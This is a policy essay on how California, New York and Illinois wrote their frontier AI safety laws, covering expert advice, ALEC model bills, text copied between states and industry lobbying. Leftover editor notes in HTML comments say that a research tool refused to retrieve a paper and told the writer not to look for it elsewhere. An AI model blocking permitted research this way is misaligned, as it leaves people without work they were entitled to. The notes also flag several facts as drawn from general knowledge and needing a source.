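| Subject | What the working group advised | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed | Excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form |
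| Scope | Do not use training compute alone; avoid generic tests of company size; make both the numbers and the measures easy to change | Compute threshold, plus a revenue test for most duties; yearly advice on changes, which the Legislature must enact |
| Publication | Disclose data sources, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects in use | Safety frameworks and transparency reports; no disclosure of data sources and little on effects in use |
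| Outside evaluation | Independent risk assessment, with legal protection for researchers who test models | Developers describe their use of outside evaluators; no required audit and no protection for such researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and weigh covering contractors | Protects reports of catastrophic dangers even if no law is broken, but only by employees who work on such risks |
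| Incidents | Mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users; start with a narrow list of harms and revise it | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from the public; a narrow list that only the Legislature can widen |

California had passed a separate law on training data in 2024, so the gap on data sources is smaller than it looks. The differences over scope and outside evaluation are more serious.

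The group proposed judging any threshold by how early a developer can know it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. SB 53 uses nearly the same criteria for the yearly review of its definitions, which is probably the clearest example of expert advice reaching the statute.

Training compute does fairly well on those criteria, since there are established ways to measure it and companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. But the group considered it a poor guide to risk. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and developers now also improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. The group concluded that a compute threshold may work best as an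 easy initial filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

SB 53 gives the threshold a much larger role. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside the law however capable it is. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act as a more flexible design. The Act uses 10^25 operations as the default test, but the regulator can consider other evidence, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models that the threshold misses.

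California's legislators knew about this weakness. In the law's findings, as copied in AGORA, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but late amendments replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

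**Outside evaluation.** The group called third-party assessment essential, arguing that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a new and complex technology. Outside researchers are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and they do not depend on the company for their income. But companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of testing. The group favoured a "safe harbor" for outside researchers, similar to the protection that software security researchers already have.

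An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Amendments in September 2025 removed that requirement, along with whistleblower protection for contractors, which left outside auditors and testers unprotected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the audit provision had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation and that the changes were meant to address the opposition's concerns. Legislators had the expert advice and chose a weaker bill, perhaps to get it signed. Illinois later required independent audits.

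The group's advice on incident reporting could be cited in support of a narrow law. The group warned that systems with overly broad criteria had buried useful reports among trivial ones, and advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms. The September amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. But the group also treated the security of model weights as a clear priority, and SB 53 does not require reporting a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. Several people who commented on the group's draft complained that it did not define terms such as "incident" and "harm" precisely, so legislators and their staff had to decide largely for themselves which incidents to cover.

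Some of those comments also questioned whether California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI at all. That worry is greater for smaller states, though they can read the group's work for free. A legislator in Montana can learn from it that compute is a weak proxy for risk without convening a panel, but using that lesson to write a better definition is harder.

### Whose priorities come with the advice

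Outside experts who advise legislators may share their funders' priorities. A philanthropist worried about human extinction will probably fund different experts from one worried about discrimination, and a technology company may prefer experts who think regulation is premature. A legislator who relies on any one of these groups might mistake a funder's view for the state of the science.

This influence probably matters most in the choice of which problem to address, before anyone drafts a definition. The California working group, following an international scientific report on AI safety, distinguished between harms for which the evidence is clear, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, and harms for which it is growing but less certain, such as biological attacks and loss of control. The frontier AI laws deal almost entirely with the second kind. That fits the concerns of a sponsor such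 as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation published a statement, signed by several hundred experts, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The sponsors did not necessarily mislead anyone. A law can be justified before the disaster it is meant to prevent has happened, and the signatories included the heads of major AI companies. Legislatures have also introduced many more bills on deepfakes than on frontier models, so concern about catastrophe has hardly kept them from addressing other issues.

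Official advice also has this problem. The governor who had just vetoed SB 53's predecessor chose the people who would advise on the new bill. Encode told CalMatters that his office then helped shape SB 53's final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

The best reply to the objection is that legislators can compare sources with different interests, if those sources publish their reasoning. For example, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote to the Assembly committee asking for changes to SB 53 and quoted the working group in support. Anthropic, which supported the bill, cited the same group's principle of "trust but verify".

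The trade groups were right that the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, as a reason. But they were wrong to claim in their letter that SB 53 applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers above the compute threshold still have to publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

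They cited the working group a second time, less convincingly, when they objected to sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models used inside a company. They claimed the group had warned against "this level of disclosure", but the passage they quoted is about how to disclose specific vulnerabilities before wider publication. SB 53 instead requires confidential summaries for a state office. Elsewhere the group wrote that companies could share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk, if the government kept it secure.

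Anyone with the bill, the letter and the working group's text can find these problems in an afternoon. The committee put much of this material in one document, its analysis, which compared the bill's provisions with the group's recommendations and included the letters from both sides. But even California's full-time legislature had little time. The last major amendments were dated 5 September, six days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A part-time legislature near the end of a 40-day session would have to make the same checks with a handful of general analysts, perhaps after hearing from only one side's experts.

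<!-- Note to the editor: the Schiff and Schiff experiment (S3) is left out. The researcher's note reports that the tool refused the paper and said not to look for it elsewhere, and it was not clear whether that also covers the authors' own post about the study. The pages held no 2025-26 evidence on legislative staff using AI models. The facts about Alex Bores, the multistate working group, the California science fellowship and Kolodin's use of ChatGPT come from general knowledge, not from the pages, and need a source. -->

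## Copying bills from other states and from interest groups

A legislator who has no time to weigh competing experts' advice can introduce text that somebody else has already written. The text may come from another state's law (much of Utah's HB 286 did) or from a model bill, ready-made text that an outside organisation offers to legislators in many states. Copying saves most of the work of drafting, which helps a legislature with little time and few staff. But a copied bill keeps the original's mistakes, and it often serves the purposes of whoever wrote it.

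### How a model bill becomes law

The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. Its members include companies and more than 2,000 state legislators, according to Morabito's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), ALEC's guide to AI legislation. Its legislator members are mostly Republican, though ALEC calls itself nonpartisan.

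One of ALEC's AI proposals shows how an interest group's bill usually reaches state legislatures. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, drafted a bill to stop states from singling out AI products for extra taxes. The group's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that ALEC's legislators and private-sector members voted to adopt the bill at their annual meeting in Indianapolis in July 2025. Any legislator in ALEC could then introduce it in their own state, and ALEC's model bills often include a blank for the state's name.

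Before such a vote, a task force of legislators and companies considers the draft. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014), gives the fullest academic account of this process. At the time, companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong to ALEC, while legislators paid $50. The New York Times had reported that corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of a task force's legislators wanted. ALEC's own policy director acknowledged that outside organisations, companies and lawyers wrote most of the bills.

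ALEC also offers legislators research and expert witnesses for hearings, much of what aides and committee analysts provide in a larger legislature. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC "a great resource" in 2012. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week between sessions. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate, was less enthusiastic, having watched fellow progressives introduce ALEC bills after hearing only one side's case. He explained that "we don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know".

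### Which legislatures pass ALEC's bills

Hertel-Fernandez argued that legislators rely on business-drafted bills when they lack policy capacity, meaning the time, staff and information to develop their own. To test this, he used an internal ALEC list of the model bills that states enacted in 1995. The list contains 231 enactments across 49 states (Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year), with a median of three per state.

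He combined the list with a survey from the same year in which legislators reported how they spent their time. For each state, he divided the time spent on activities such as campaigning and helping constituents by the time spent on policy work, such as studying and developing bills. He also included an index of legislative professionalism and measures of ideology and ties to business.

Hertel-Fernandez then fitted negative binomial models, a type of regression for counts that works well when a few states have far more bills than the rest. In simplified form:

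expected enactments = exp(a + b × time ratio + c × professionalism + d × liberalism + …)

Because of the exponential, each factor multiplies the expected number of enactments instead of adding a fixed number of bills.

The model predicts about 14 enactments where legislators spend the least time on policy and about 2 where they spend the most, but this difference between the extremes is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The results for more typical differences are firmer. A one-standard-deviation increase in the time ratio is associated with nearly three more enactments, and the same increase in professionalism with nearly two fewer.

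Hertel-Fernandez also concluded that conservatism magnifies the effect of low capacity. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures was eleven bills in the most conservative state. In the most liberal state, the gap was three bills and not statistically significant.

 <!-- Note to the editor: in this section, the 2019 newspaper count, Jansa, Hansen and Gray, Balla's finding, the details on the insurance commissioners and the Uniform Law Commission, party control of Illinois in 1995, and the California origin of the whistleblower process come from general knowledge, not from the pages, and need a source. -->

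The evidence for that last step is weaker than the two gaps suggest. The regression term that tests for it is close to zero (0.008, with a standard error of 0.049). The gap would be wider in conservative states even without any such magnifying effect, because the model multiplies each state's expected total instead of adding a fixed number of bills. If low professionalism doubles the expected total, a state that would have had eight bills gains eight more, while a state that would have had three gains only three more.

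The comparison of individual legislators is more persuasive because it controls for differences between states. Hertel-Fernandez examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership post were predicted to take about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts. Committee leaders have better access to committee staff, but they also tend to be more experienced, so staff may not explain the whole difference.

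The study has other limits. It covers a single year and relies on ALEC's own list of enactments, although ALEC compiled the list for internal use. Hertel-Fernandez checked ten states and matched nearly all the listed bills to real legislation. The regressions could not account for ALEC's focus on particular states and issues. Like the research on professionalism generally, the study shows only a correlation.

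Whether a legislature is full-time is evidently a poor guide, on its own, to how many ALEC bills it enacts. Illinois's full-time legislature enacted 11 in 1995, level with Indiana and behind only Virginia (21) and Arkansas (12). Its legislators also introduced the most, 52, so about one in five passed. Part-time Montana enacted 10, but part-time Rhode Island and Vermont were near the bottom, along with full-time California and New York. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in Illinois that year, which probably helps explain its total.

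Hertel-Fernandez summarises a contrasting argument from a 2012 book on campaign contributions by Lynda Powell, another political scientist. She argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures because seats there are worth more, so candidates spend more to win them and need more from donors. The two findings are compatible, since ALEC gives legislators text and research but makes no campaign contributions. Part-time legislatures may be more exposed to groups that provide bills, while full-time legislatures may be more exposed to groups that give money.

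Hertel-Fernandez (2014) reports in *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity* that part-time citizen legislatures were the most receptive to national businesses working through ALEC. He calls this "a deep irony" because supporters of these legislatures often argue that part-time members are closer to ordinary people.

### Measuring copied text

Researchers can also look for copying in the bills themselves, using much the same software that universities use to catch plagiarism. One simple method is to split each text into overlapping sequences of words and calculate what share the two texts have in common:

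similarity = sequences in both texts ÷ distinct sequences in either text

Two Illinois definitions of a foundation model show how this similarity is calculated. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, an earlier frontier AI bill, required a model to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". SB 315 uses "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The first phrase contains five three-word sequences and the second contains six. They share two, "a wide range" and "wide range of", which leaves nine distinct sequences, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22.

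The phrases mean nearly the same thing but have a low similarity score, and the words they share are ordinary English. Researchers therefore usually look for longer matches and try to exclude standard legal phrases. A real copy is easy to spot. The 45-word central clause of Montana's Right to Compute Act, a 2025 law that limits government restrictions on computing, appears word for word in ALEC's model bill of the same name, for a similarity score of 1.

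Matching text does not show who copied whom. Montana's law came before ALEC's model bill, and Morabito writes that the law "helped inspire" it. Software designed to always treat an interest group's version as the original would wrongly count Montana's law as the copy.

Counts of copied bills vary greatly with the definition and the period.

| Who counted | What they counted | Introduced | Enacted |
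|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC | Bills based on its models, 2009 | 826 | 115 |
| Jackman | Bills matching 169 ALEC models, 2011–12 | 132 | 12 |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | Bills that visibly include ALEC text | About 10,000 | About 1,500 |
| USA Today and partners | Bills copied almost entirely from any group's models, over eight years | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 |

Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) reported the second count, by Molly Jackman of the Brookings Institution. The six states with the most matching bills were West Virginia, Oklahoma, Mississippi, Arizona, Kansas and Montana, all of which have part-time or hybrid legislatures. Democrats sponsored almost 18 percent of the matching bills.

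The third count comes from Hertel-Fernandez's later book, *State Capture*, which Farrell (2019) reviewed in *The Lavatories of Democracy*. Hertel-Fernandez and his collaborator Konstantin Kashin scanned old bills in state libraries and ran them through plagiarism-detection software. States with lower pay, shorter sessions and less research help were substantially more likely to introduce and pass bills containing ALEC text. This strengthens the 1995 result, which no longer depends on one year or on ALEC's own list.

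USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the last count in 2019. It covers industry groups and advocates of every political leaning, so its similarity to the ALEC-only total is a coincidence.

States also copy from each other. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Jansa, Hansen and Gray compared the wording of state laws as policies spread and found that less professional legislatures copied more of the text of earlier adopters. The copied laws are not necessarily worse, since a state with few staff may do better to leave a good original unchanged.

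### When copying helps

Some model laws let small legislatures share expertise that few could afford on their own. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, for example, consists of the states' chief insurance regulators, who supervise insurers every day, employ specialists such as actuaries, and soon find out when a rule does not work. A legislature that enacts one of the association's model laws benefits from that experience.

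The Uniform Law Commission does similar work on subjects such as commercial law. Its members, all lawyers appointed by the states, debate each draft line by line at two or more annual meetings. Nearly every state has enacted the commission's model law on electronic signatures and records.

Such bodies are not free of outside interests, since insurers comment on the commissioners' drafts and some commissioners later work in the industry. But the people who write the text generally have to administer it or defend it to other specialists, and they work slowly enough for others to find mistakes. A state whose commissioner served on the committee responsible for a model law also has an official who understands the text. Steven Balla found in 2001 that such states were more likely to adopt a model law on health maintenance organisations.

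Frontier AI had no equivalent group when California wrote SB 53, because no state had regulators with years of experience supervising AI companies. New York's new office might eventually provide some of that experience.

An interest group can pool expertise too. A commenter on Farrell's review recalled spending a summer as an ALEC intern researching how states dealt with illegal tyre dumps. The lesson was to pay for disposal only after someone had destroyed or refurbished the tyres. This is only an anecdote, but a legislator with no staff could use that advice regardless of who funded the research.

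Copying does most harm when a law spreads before anyone has found its faults. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* gives an example from California, which in 2025 required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, warning of unintended consequences and threats to privacy. By then, according to R Street, the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. R Street is a free-market think tank that opposes most such rules, and the same article recommends ALEC's model bills. Its point about timing still holds, and it applies equally to ALEC's bills.

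### ALEC's AI bills

Morabito's toolkit contains seven model AI policies, none of which places safety duties on frontier developers. Two deal with sexual deepfakes. A third would confirm that existing discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI, and a fourth is the ban on special AI taxes. A resolution favours free-market solutions and the enforcement of existing rules.

The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act would set up an office to advise the legislature, which could help part-time legislators. But ALEC wants this office to be "laser-focused on studying and removing regulatory barriers" as well as on finding gaps in the law. The office would also grant companies temporary relief from existing rules while they experiment. Its advice might therefore lean towards less regulation.

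ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is the model bill that bears most directly on frontier AI laws. It would let the government restrict the lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, which supports such laws, cite California's SB 1047 as the kind of bill they want to prevent. They object to rules based on an AI model's scale and computing power instead of on demonstrated harm.

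It is less clear how the act would affect a frontier AI law. A ban on releasing risky models would probably restrict someone's use of a computer, but a duty to publish a safety framework arguably would not. Because a legislature can override an ordinary statute by passing another one, the act might constrain agencies and local governments more than future legislators, unless a state put the right in its constitution.

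Montana's part-time legislature enacted the original right-to-compute law in 2025. Barkley and Chinault credit the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with helping to bring it about. ALEC turned the law into a model bill, and legislators in other states then took up the idea. The model bill's central clause is essentially identical to Montana's, but ALEC left out the one new duty that Montana had placed on users of AI. R Street's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* nevertheless calls the model as a whole "essentially identical" to Montana's law.

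That duty is in section 4 of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure must develop a risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill's title referred to "shutdown capabilities" instead. The drafting is poor in places:

- The operator has to develop the policy after deploying the system, although many of the risks would be easier to deal with beforehand.
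- An AI system counts as critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but the law never defines that term. The same phrases appear in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which may be where they came from.
- The law refers to a standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", almost certainly a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI.

ALEC avoided passing on these faults by removing section 4, but the removal created a new one. Its model bill still lists risk policies for critical infrastructure among the government's compelling interests, yet it no longer defines the two terms that item depends on, "artificial intelligence system" and "critical infrastructure facility".

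ALEC also kept some of Montana's unclear wording. Both texts describe computational resources as "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", which presumably should have been "existing in some other form". The central clause has a more important ambiguity. After referring to government actions that restrict computing, it adds "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights". This could mean that every restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. A court might have to decide which, and every state that copied the clause would face the same dispute.

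So far, few states seem to have enacted it. As of spring 2026, Barkley and Chinault listed Montana's law as the only one enacted and bills as pending in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire. R Street also mentioned South Dakota. Of these states, New Hampshire and South Dakota have part-time legislatures.

New Hampshire, the clearest test of ALEC's model bill in a part-time legislature, shows that such legislatures do not always pass ready-made bills. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* describes HB 1124 as building on the ALEC text. Legislators had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject. HB 1124 got further, reaching a Senate vote in May 2026, but it ended up in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

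### Where the text of Illinois SB 315 came from

Illinois's full-time legislature copied extensively in its frontier AI law. According to Digital Policy Alert, SB 315 dates from January 2025, but a Senate floor amendment later replaced its entire text with the frontier AI act. A search for copied language that covered only bills as introduced would have missed the copying.

Most of the Illinois bill's replacement text can be traced to an earlier source. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the definitions of covered models and developers "materially identical" to those in California and New York, which had largely adopted California's text.

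| Provision in SB 315 | Nearest earlier text | Main change in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, revenue test, catastrophic risk | California | None of substance |
| Transparency reports | California | Large developers' risk summaries must be machine-readable |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | California | Little |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York | Different wording for when the clock starts |
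| Registration of large developers, with fees | New York | Renewal every year instead of every two years |
| Penalties of $1 million, then $3 million | New York | None |
| Anonymous internal reporting by staff, with monthly updates | California and the earlier Illinois bill | Little |
| Yearly independent audit | The earlier Illinois bill | Stricter rules on auditors |

Davis Wright Tremaine also lists a bar on local AI regulation among the state's additions.

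The audit is the most important addition, and Illinois legislators had already proposed one in an earlier bill. That bill would have required developers that had trained a model at a computing cost of at least $100 million to hire a "reputable" auditor every year and publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. Its findings closely resemble those of California's SB 1047, which also included yearly audits. Illinois enacted a requirement that California had considered twice and dropped.

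SB 315 is much more precise about who may do the audit. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also see unredacted documents, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest.

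The Illinois General Assembly left a useful check out of SB 315. The earlier bill required the auditor to point out any part of a developer's safety protocol that was too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. Under SB 315, the auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements. Since large developers write their own safety frameworks, a company could make compliance easier by making its promises vague. The auditor may still recommend improvements, but only if there are material deviations to report.

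Illinois also copied California's narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights, although a Utah House committee had approved the broader wording in HB 286 nearly four months before the Illinois Senate passed SB 315.

Illinois had reasons to keep California's wording. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with the other two laws to need only modest adjustments in Illinois, apart from the audit, and OpenAI had campaigned for matching state laws. But Illinois departed from the template to add the audit, and requiring companies to report stolen weights would have been a much smaller change.

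## How AI companies have shaped state bills

The California text that New York and Illinois copied had changed substantially in the weeks before it passed. Nearly all the late changes made the law easier on AI developers, and industry lobbyists had asked for at least some of them. It is harder to establish who asked for what, because California's legislators have kept the relevant correspondence private and New York's governor negotiated in private.

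### California's September amendments

In July 2025, an Assembly committee made SB 53 stricter by adding yearly independent audits, and approved the bill without a dissenting vote despite the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits were to start in 2030 to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

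Less than two months later the audits were gone. In its analysis for the hearing on 11 September, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed 13 changes since its earlier vote and put them down to "opposition concerns". Besides the audits, legislators had dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent. They had also:

- raised the revenue test for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million;
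- exempted false statements about catastrophic risk if the company had made them reasonably and in good faith;
- let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, instead of publishing their assessments;
- barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

The committee did not say which group had asked for each change. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people involved. When the newsroom requested the legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but nothing they had sent to Wiener or his staff. California's open-records law allows legislators to withhold such correspondence but does not require them to.

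Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers because they feared that staff might reveal trade secrets or drag the companies into public disputes. Wiener's spokesman acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Wiener had also written to several AI companies in July to ask how to improve the bill.

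There is fairly good evidence that companies influenced the whistleblower provisions. Opponents' letters objected to the early wording, a sponsor has described the companies' argument, and the text changed in their favor between 2 and 5 September. There is little public evidence that companies influenced the lower penalty, the higher revenue test or the narrower incident reports, beyond the committee's phrase and the timing. According to CalMatters, Encode attributed the last amendments to talks with "stakeholders" as well as the governor's office, so it is unclear how much the companies asked for directly.

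According to the committee, SB 53 lets an employee in a safety role report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, which includes harm that has not happened yet. The Public Press therefore overstates one result of these edits when it reports that the law does not protect employees who raise a concern before anyone has been hurt. The law does limit who may report and how large the danger must be.

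David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators on AI, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that technology lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may", often at the last moment.

### New York's replacement text

Assembly Member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sent the leading developers one draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill. Some gave "very substantive engagement", he said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, but venture capital groups in California declined to suggest edits and later spent heavily against the bill.

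Before either house voted on the RAISE Act, amendments removed two of its main provisions, a requirement for outside audits and protections for whistleblowers, including contractors. Both were gone by June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores explained that New York's labour law already did most, if not all, of what the whistleblower section would have done. MultiState does not explain why the audit requirement was removed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes New York as having passed an audit requirement and then "quietly stripped" it under industry influence, but the requirement seems to have been removed before the bill passed.

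Events after the legislature passed the bill are much better documented. A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill that passed in June. In the meantime, she can negotiate changes with its sponsors and the legislature's leaders, and she can veto the bill if they don't agree. If they do, she signs the original, and the legislature makes the changes in the next session through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The public usually sees the agreed wording only when that second bill appears.

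The delay gave lobbyists six months to try to influence Governor Kathy Hochul. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two trade groups, asked her to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state in 2025. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

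Of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and polls put public support at 84 percent. Bores, who supported the bill, co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the local industry association, also helped her raise money. Because both sides raised money for her, the donations alone don't show why she chose as she did. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions".

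On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent the sponsors a version of the RAISE Act that replaced their entire text with wording taken almost verbatim from California's SB 53. Lapowsky first reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two unnamed people who had reviewed the document. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* and Dayen, in The American Prospect, reported the same from their own unnamed sources. Gounardes has since confirmed on the record that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach.

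| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's text, 9 December | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in Hochul's text |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release allowed | No ban | No ban |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier ones | Some covered | Not covered | Not covered |
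| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The sponsors had ten days to bargain, and they recovered more than the table suggests. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that developers must explain in detail how they "handle" risks, where Hochul's text had said "approach". A company must also report any incident that it reasonably believes has occurred. The sponsors also gained the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make further rules. Bores argued that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

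One of the lost provisions was a deliberate improvement on California's law. Gounardes's bill would have required developers to report any theft of model weights. California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which he regarded as a loophole. Hochul's text included the same condition. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," Gounardes told the Public Press, and said he intended to try again.

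The Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from California's law match the original text by about 95 percent. The figure covers only those provisions, which would naturally match closely, and the newsroom does not explain how it calculated the match. The 455-line amendment also provides for an office, registration and fees that California's law lacks. Still, the estimate supports what the unnamed sources said about where the wording came from.

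It is less clear that Hochul was simply doing what the industry asked, and any account of her motives is speculation. Axios reported that AI companies had been urging her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and Dayen notes that a Tech:NYC representative had said publicly that her organisation wanted the same. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that the governor's text went further than the group was asking. One of them guessed that an attack advertisement against Bores, released that week by a political committee called Leading the Future, had "scared her". President Trump was also promising an order against state AI laws, and a law matching California's may have looked easier to defend.

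Early press accounts of the deal show how poorly the process informs the public. In December the Public Press wrote that the sponsors had kept their bill's stronger accountability provisions. After the amendment's text became available, the Public Press described the amendment as a wholesale rewrite that had removed most of those provisions.

### Illinois keeps its audits

The Illinois debate differed from the other two in that it was short, the two best-known developers publicly backed the bill, and there is a published account of who requested the amendments. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) follows SB 315 through the Senate. Supporters announced the frontier AI text on 13 May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it.

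Most of the argument was about the audits. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that the first version would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor. Amendments a week later specified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect a company's confidential information. They also delayed some duties until 2028, added registration and fees, and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert attributes the changes to recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. She does not say which changes came from whom, but even this is more than California has disclosed.

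TechNet's representative still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the audit requirement as premature. NYU Stern's centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement should encourage an auditing profession to form. This seems right, but a deadline does not guarantee that there will be enough qualified auditors.

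Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, made a weaker objection. He called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, but the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He also said they broke a principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework".

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Schweikert and Capitol News Illinois. OpenAI's support surprised some of its critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom the company had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53. Calvin told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*) that he would have expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the other two laws "without audits".

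The company may have found the Illinois version easy to accept because the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe. Anthropic's role is less clear. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reported in May that Anthropic was backing a competing Illinois bill, but Anthropic testified for SB 315 and asked for some of its amendments.

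### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the company's approach to the states "reverse federalism", meaning that large states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI whatever the companies did, and that the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose.

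*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) makes the fullest case for matching state laws. Lehane would prefer a federal law but argues that, until there is one, states should agree on three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that rules that differ from state to state would be hard to enforce and would take money that companies, especially small ones, could spend on safety. Matching laws would also give Congress something to build on.

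Lehane wants the states' role to stop there. He warns against "mission creep" and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews of models to federal experts with access to classified systems, who can do them better. This is a reasonable point about capacity, and it would apply even more to a state like Wyoming. It also suits a company that would rather deal with one tester than fifty.

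Lehane told Politico that he modeled the strategy on the technology industry's success in getting nearly identical data privacy laws through many statehouses while Congress failed to act. Privacy advocates generally consider those laws too favorable to the industry, partly because they prevent people from suing over violations. Lehane responds that OpenAI is asking for relatively strong safety rules this time because the public needs some confidence in the technology.

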